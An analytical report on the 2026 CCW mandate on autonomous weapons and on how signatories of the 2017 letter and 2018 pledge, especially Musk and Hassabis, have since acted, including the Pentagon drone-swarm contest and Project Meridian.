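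At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases were gone by 3:30, and negotiators announced a deal an hour later.

The consensus rule usually works this way. Russia only had to keep refusing, without persuading anyone or offering a text of its own, while countries that feared leaving with nothing rewrote their own proposal. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that this fear was why Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours. Under the rule, Russia's refusal also meant that other governments that disliked a treaty did not have to block it themselves, and it is hard to know how many would have.

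### The 2028 mandate

Under the decision, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. They will also consider whether the law needs developing. In their report to the 2028 annual meeting, they must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session opens on 1 March 2027. The conference also endorsed the September elements and added one full-time post to the CCW's small support staff.

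Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the large majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal.

Nakamitsu has a point about the task. Until 2026 the experts were collecting elements for a possible instrument, and now they have to write one. Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they had sought is also too strong for the United States, which had wanted five years and a promise that the result would not be binding. But the campaigners are right on the most important point. The experts need consensus to recommend a protocol, and members would then need consensus to adopt it, so Russia has two more chances to refuse. The word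 "elaborate" is not promising either. The experts' 2021 mandate used the same verb, and five years later they still had no treaty to negotiate.

Supporters have a way to start negotiations without Russia. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN must call a negotiating conference if a majority of members agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65, and 66 members had already accepted the rolling text as a basis for negotiations. Some of them might be unwilling to override a great power, though. The article also requires states to adopt any new protocol in the same manner as the convention. They adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote, so Russia could argue that the conference needed consensus too.

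### What the letter changed

The founders' letter does not appear to have changed any CCW decision. Members had created the experts' group eight months before the letter appeared, and the November 2017 session was already scheduled. At that session they agreed to meet for ten days in 2018, the same number they had originally planned for 2017, and left the group's mandate unchanged.

The letter may have contributed to two changes that November. One was a set of new rules on budgets and contributions. Walsh's complaints about unpaid dues may have embarrassed some governments, but the arrears also affected other disarmament treaties, so governments had reason to act anyway. The other was that Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the states calling for a ban, which raised the total from 19 to 22. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was lobbying delegations at the same time, so the letter probably deserves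 little of the credit, if any.

The letter and the guiding principle both mention terrorists and hackers, but that is weak evidence too. Researchers had already raised the danger of terrorists in 2015, and diplomats did not need the letter to know that an enemy might hack a weapon.

Parliaments provide clearer evidence that politicians noticed the letter. In September 2018 the European Parliament voted by 566 to 47 for a resolution that urged EU governments to work towards a binding prohibition, and its preamble cites the letter from the 116 founders. But the Parliament had already called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in a 2014 resolution on armed drones, so the letter gave its members a new argument for a position they already held. The Parliament also does not control what EU governments do in Geneva, and in 2026 France and Germany were still unwilling to insist on a fully binding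 protocol.

The letter is also among the Dutch parliament's papers. In 2016, the Dutch government had accepted meaningful human control as its standard, on its advisers' recommendation, and had rejected a moratorium on developing fully autonomous weapons as unworkable. Eight years later, its ambassador was chairing the experts and drafting the rolling text, but that work followed the 2016 policy more closely than anything the founders had asked for.

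## What Musk and other signatories did about autonomous weapons afterwards

In the 2017 letter, the signatories asked governments to act but made no commitments themselves. Many of them made one in summer 2018 by signing a pledge that the Future of Life Institute announced at the IJCAI conference in Stockholm.

### The 2018 pledge

In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), the signatories agree that nobody should ever delegate to a machine the decision to take a human life. They call on governments to create strong international norms and laws against lethal autonomous weapons, which they describe as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". They promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

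More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by its announcement on 18 July, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). The individuals included Musk, Hassabis, Russell, Bengio and Walsh, and the organisations included Google DeepMind and Clearpath Robotics. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) pointed out that the signatories had never before pledged individually not to develop the weapons.

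The signatories say they are binding themselves because the laws they want do not yet exist. The promise is therefore meant for the period without a treaty, which has not ended. The text does not define "support", and it contains no means of enforcement or procedure for withdrawing. It is also unclear how far an individual's signature applies to a company that the individual runs. The institute's announcement mentions none of Musk's companies.

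### Musk and the drone swarms

Musk soon began to describe autonomous drones as inevitable. In February 2020 he told a US Air Force conference in Florida that the era of the fighter jet had passed and that locally autonomous drones were the future of war. He added that he expected this but did not want it. In November 2024 he wrote on X that "idiots" were still building crewed fighters like the F-35. These remarks are the closest he has come to explaining his present view, and he does not appear to have said publicly how his companies' later work fits with the pledge.

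That work began on 13 January 2026, when the Pentagon launched a contest with $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator". The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes this as software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into "machine execution" by a mixed force of drones. The Pentagon wanted any servicemember to be able to give the orders in plain English, so that it would not have to train a remote pilot for every drone and robot boat, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026).

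The organisers planned five phases over six months, starting with software and moving on to real-world tests. The later phases included target acquisition and ultimately engagement, or attacking the target, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. A defence official said at the launch that how people and machines interacted would directly affect how lethal the systems were.

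SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, Musk's AI company, were among the few entrants in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone technology, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in February. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) described this as a "potentially controversial departure" for Musk, who had earlier argued against making "new tools for killing people", a phrase from the 2015 letter he signed. SpaceX was already a large defence contractor, but it supplied rockets and satellites rather than software that controls offensive weapons.

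OpenAI took part in the same contest through a partner, Applied Intuition, but limited its contribution to functions such as voice control. Its technology was not to operate the swarms, select targets or form part of a weapon. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the whole project. Several defence officials told Bloomberg they would prefer limits closer to OpenAI's, with generative AI translating commands but not controlling how the drones behave.

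On 19 November 2026, the same week as the Review Conference in Geneva, the Pentagon announced that the programme had "advanced". According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), a Navy SEAL who helps run the Pentagon's work on unmanned systems said the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". It is unclear how SpaceX and xAI fared.

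### Project Meridian

By then Musk was also advising the Pentagon on what weapons it should have. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Musk would lead with Newt Gingrich, the former House Speaker, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Demarest (2026) noted in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* that this was Musk's first official role advising the Trump administration since his public feud with the president in 2025.

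The study's leaders have 120 days, until 28 January 2027, to produce a public report with a classified annex. They are to identify the weapons and technologies that troops will need and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. Hegseth's memo lists autonomy, AI and robotics among the fields that will change how wars are fought, according to *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America's future wars* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hegseth told his audience that the project was "not about developing new strategies or new policies". On that description, the study does not cover limits on autonomous weapons. He also announced a new command for autonomous warfare on the same day.

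Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued on 2 November. In their *Complaint* (2026), they argue that the project is a federal advisory committee, which by law needs a charter, open meetings and records, and a fair balance of members. It had already met at least twice in private. They object that Musk and Luckey lead major defence contractors with a financial interest in the recommendations, and that no member is there to raise the risks of relying on AI in war. According to Forster's *Pentagon Pete’s New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing* (2026), the plaintiffs put SpaceX's defence contracts at roughly $8 billion and Anduril's at around $25 billion.

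Before the lawsuit, a Pentagon spokesperson told NPR that MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applies conflict-of-interest safeguards. But the department did not say whether Musk and Luckey were serving as special government employees or contractors, and their companies did not respond to NPR's questions about conflicts, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026).

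Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) replied that the Pentagon was trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service", which was not how the memo described its work (Federal News Network, *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee*, 2026). Amey has a point, since Hegseth chose the leaders himself and announced them by name. MITRE's safeguards may still be real, but outsiders cannot judge them while the meetings are closed. On 16 November the groups asked the court to halt the project and preserve its records (POGO, *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*, 2026).

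Musk could have a conflict of interest without having broken a promise, or the reverse. The lawsuit would be much the same if he had never signed anything about autonomous weapons.

### Has Musk reversed himself?

Whether the contest conflicts with anything Musk signed depends first on how the swarm's targets are chosen. If a commander orders, "Destroy the tank beside the bridge", and the software only works out which drone should go and by what route, a person has chosen the target and the swarm is not a lethal autonomous weapon. If the order is "Destroy any armour in the valley", the drones have to find and identify the tanks themselves. The swarm then selects and attacks targets without further intervention, much as the Harpy does with radars.

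The same software could probably carry out both orders. Having an operator "at the center" does not settle the matter either, because the Harpy has operators too. The important question is whether a person must approve each target, which the public descriptions of the contest do not specify. There is also a practical reason for doubt, because the software is meant to let one person command many drones, and the more drones that person commands, the less time they have to examine each target.

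Musk's defenders could fairly argue that an orchestrator that only passes on orders is a control system and not a weapon, and that it may even strengthen human control by making a swarm easier to direct. The argument is much weaker if the system's developers also work on target acquisition and engagement.

Musk's conduct is easiest to defend when judged against the 2017 letter. People who ask for a common rule do not promise to follow it before others do. A government can campaign for a disarmament treaty and keep its weapons until its rivals sign, and few would call it hypocritical. Musk could add that Russia has already used a drone that picked its own target, and that American restraint would not have prevented that.

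The best reply is that the founders were warning about an arms race, and each new entrant speeds it up. A company that earns money from such weapons also gains a reason to oppose the treaty. Having weapons while asking for a treaty is consistent only if one continues to ask, and there is no public sign that Musk has pressed the US government to accept one. The United States voted against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons a month after he took the Meridian post.

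None of this makes Musk's conduct a breach of the letter. The absence of a treaty does not excuse breaking the pledge, however, because the signatories gave that absence as their reason for making it. Signing as an individual is not much of a defence either. Musk promised not to "participate in" or "support" the development of lethal autonomous weapons, and the chief executive of a company that develops one probably could not avoid doing both.

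Musk's remaining defence is that SpaceX's system would always leave the choice of target to a person. Even if SpaceX intends that, it may not be able to insist on it. Anthropic, another AI company, asked the Pentagon to guarantee that it would not use Anthropic's AI to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon refused and maintained that it could use commercial AI in any lawful way, regardless of the manufacturer's rules.

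The pledge supports the charge that Musk reversed his position fairly strongly, and the 2017 letter only weakly, but proof would require details of the software that are not public. Project Meridian strengthens the case but does not settle it. Advice to build weapons that choose their own human targets would surely count as support for their development, but the report is not due until January. Musk may also have changed his mind since 2018, in which case he could withdraw his name from the pledge and explain why.

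### Hassabis and Google

Thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google responded in June 2018, a month before the Stockholm announcement, with a set of AI principles that listed things it would not build. The list included weapons, whether or not a person controlled them, so Google's promise covered more than the pledge did.

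Google deleted the list in February 2025. Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, explained the new principles in a blog post. They argued that there was global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims.

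This clearly reversed company policy, but it did not by itself break the pledge that Hassabis and DeepMind had signed. Google can now make a weapon that a person aims and fires, which the pledge did not rule out. If Google made one that chose its own targets, Hassabis would be in much the same position as Musk.

Google submitted a proposal to the drone contest and was among the successful entrants, then withdrew on 11 February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The order of events suggests that the review mattered, but does not prove that ethics was the deciding reason. Google left even though it had formally given up its ban on weapons, and five days later Bloomberg reported that Musk's companies were in the contest. Google's exit also slightly weakens the argument from inevitability, because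 no one forced the company to help, even though the programme went on without it.

### Suleyman and the organisers

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and has led Microsoft's AI division since 2024. His book *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, still presents cheap autonomous drones as a danger because they would let small groups carry out attacks that once required an army. More recently he has argued for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control. This is broadly consistent with the pledge, but it is a general principle for AI and does not specify which military work Microsoft, a large supplier to armed forces, should refuse.

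The letter's organisers and academic signatories have found it easier to be consistent, since most of them do not run companies that sell to armies. Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that use facial recognition to hunt people. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017. Walsh kept criticising autonomous weapons, including a Russian landmine whose makers advertised its AI as a way to spare civilians. In June 2022 Russia barred him and more than a hundred other Australians from entering the country.

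Clearpath, Gariepy's company, had more to lose because it sold robots and had military customers. It had refused to build killer robots since 2014 and signed the 2018 pledge as an organisation. Rockwell Automation, an American industrial group, bought Clearpath in 2023. The pledge has no provision for a change of owner, so whether it still binds Clearpath depends largely on Rockwell.
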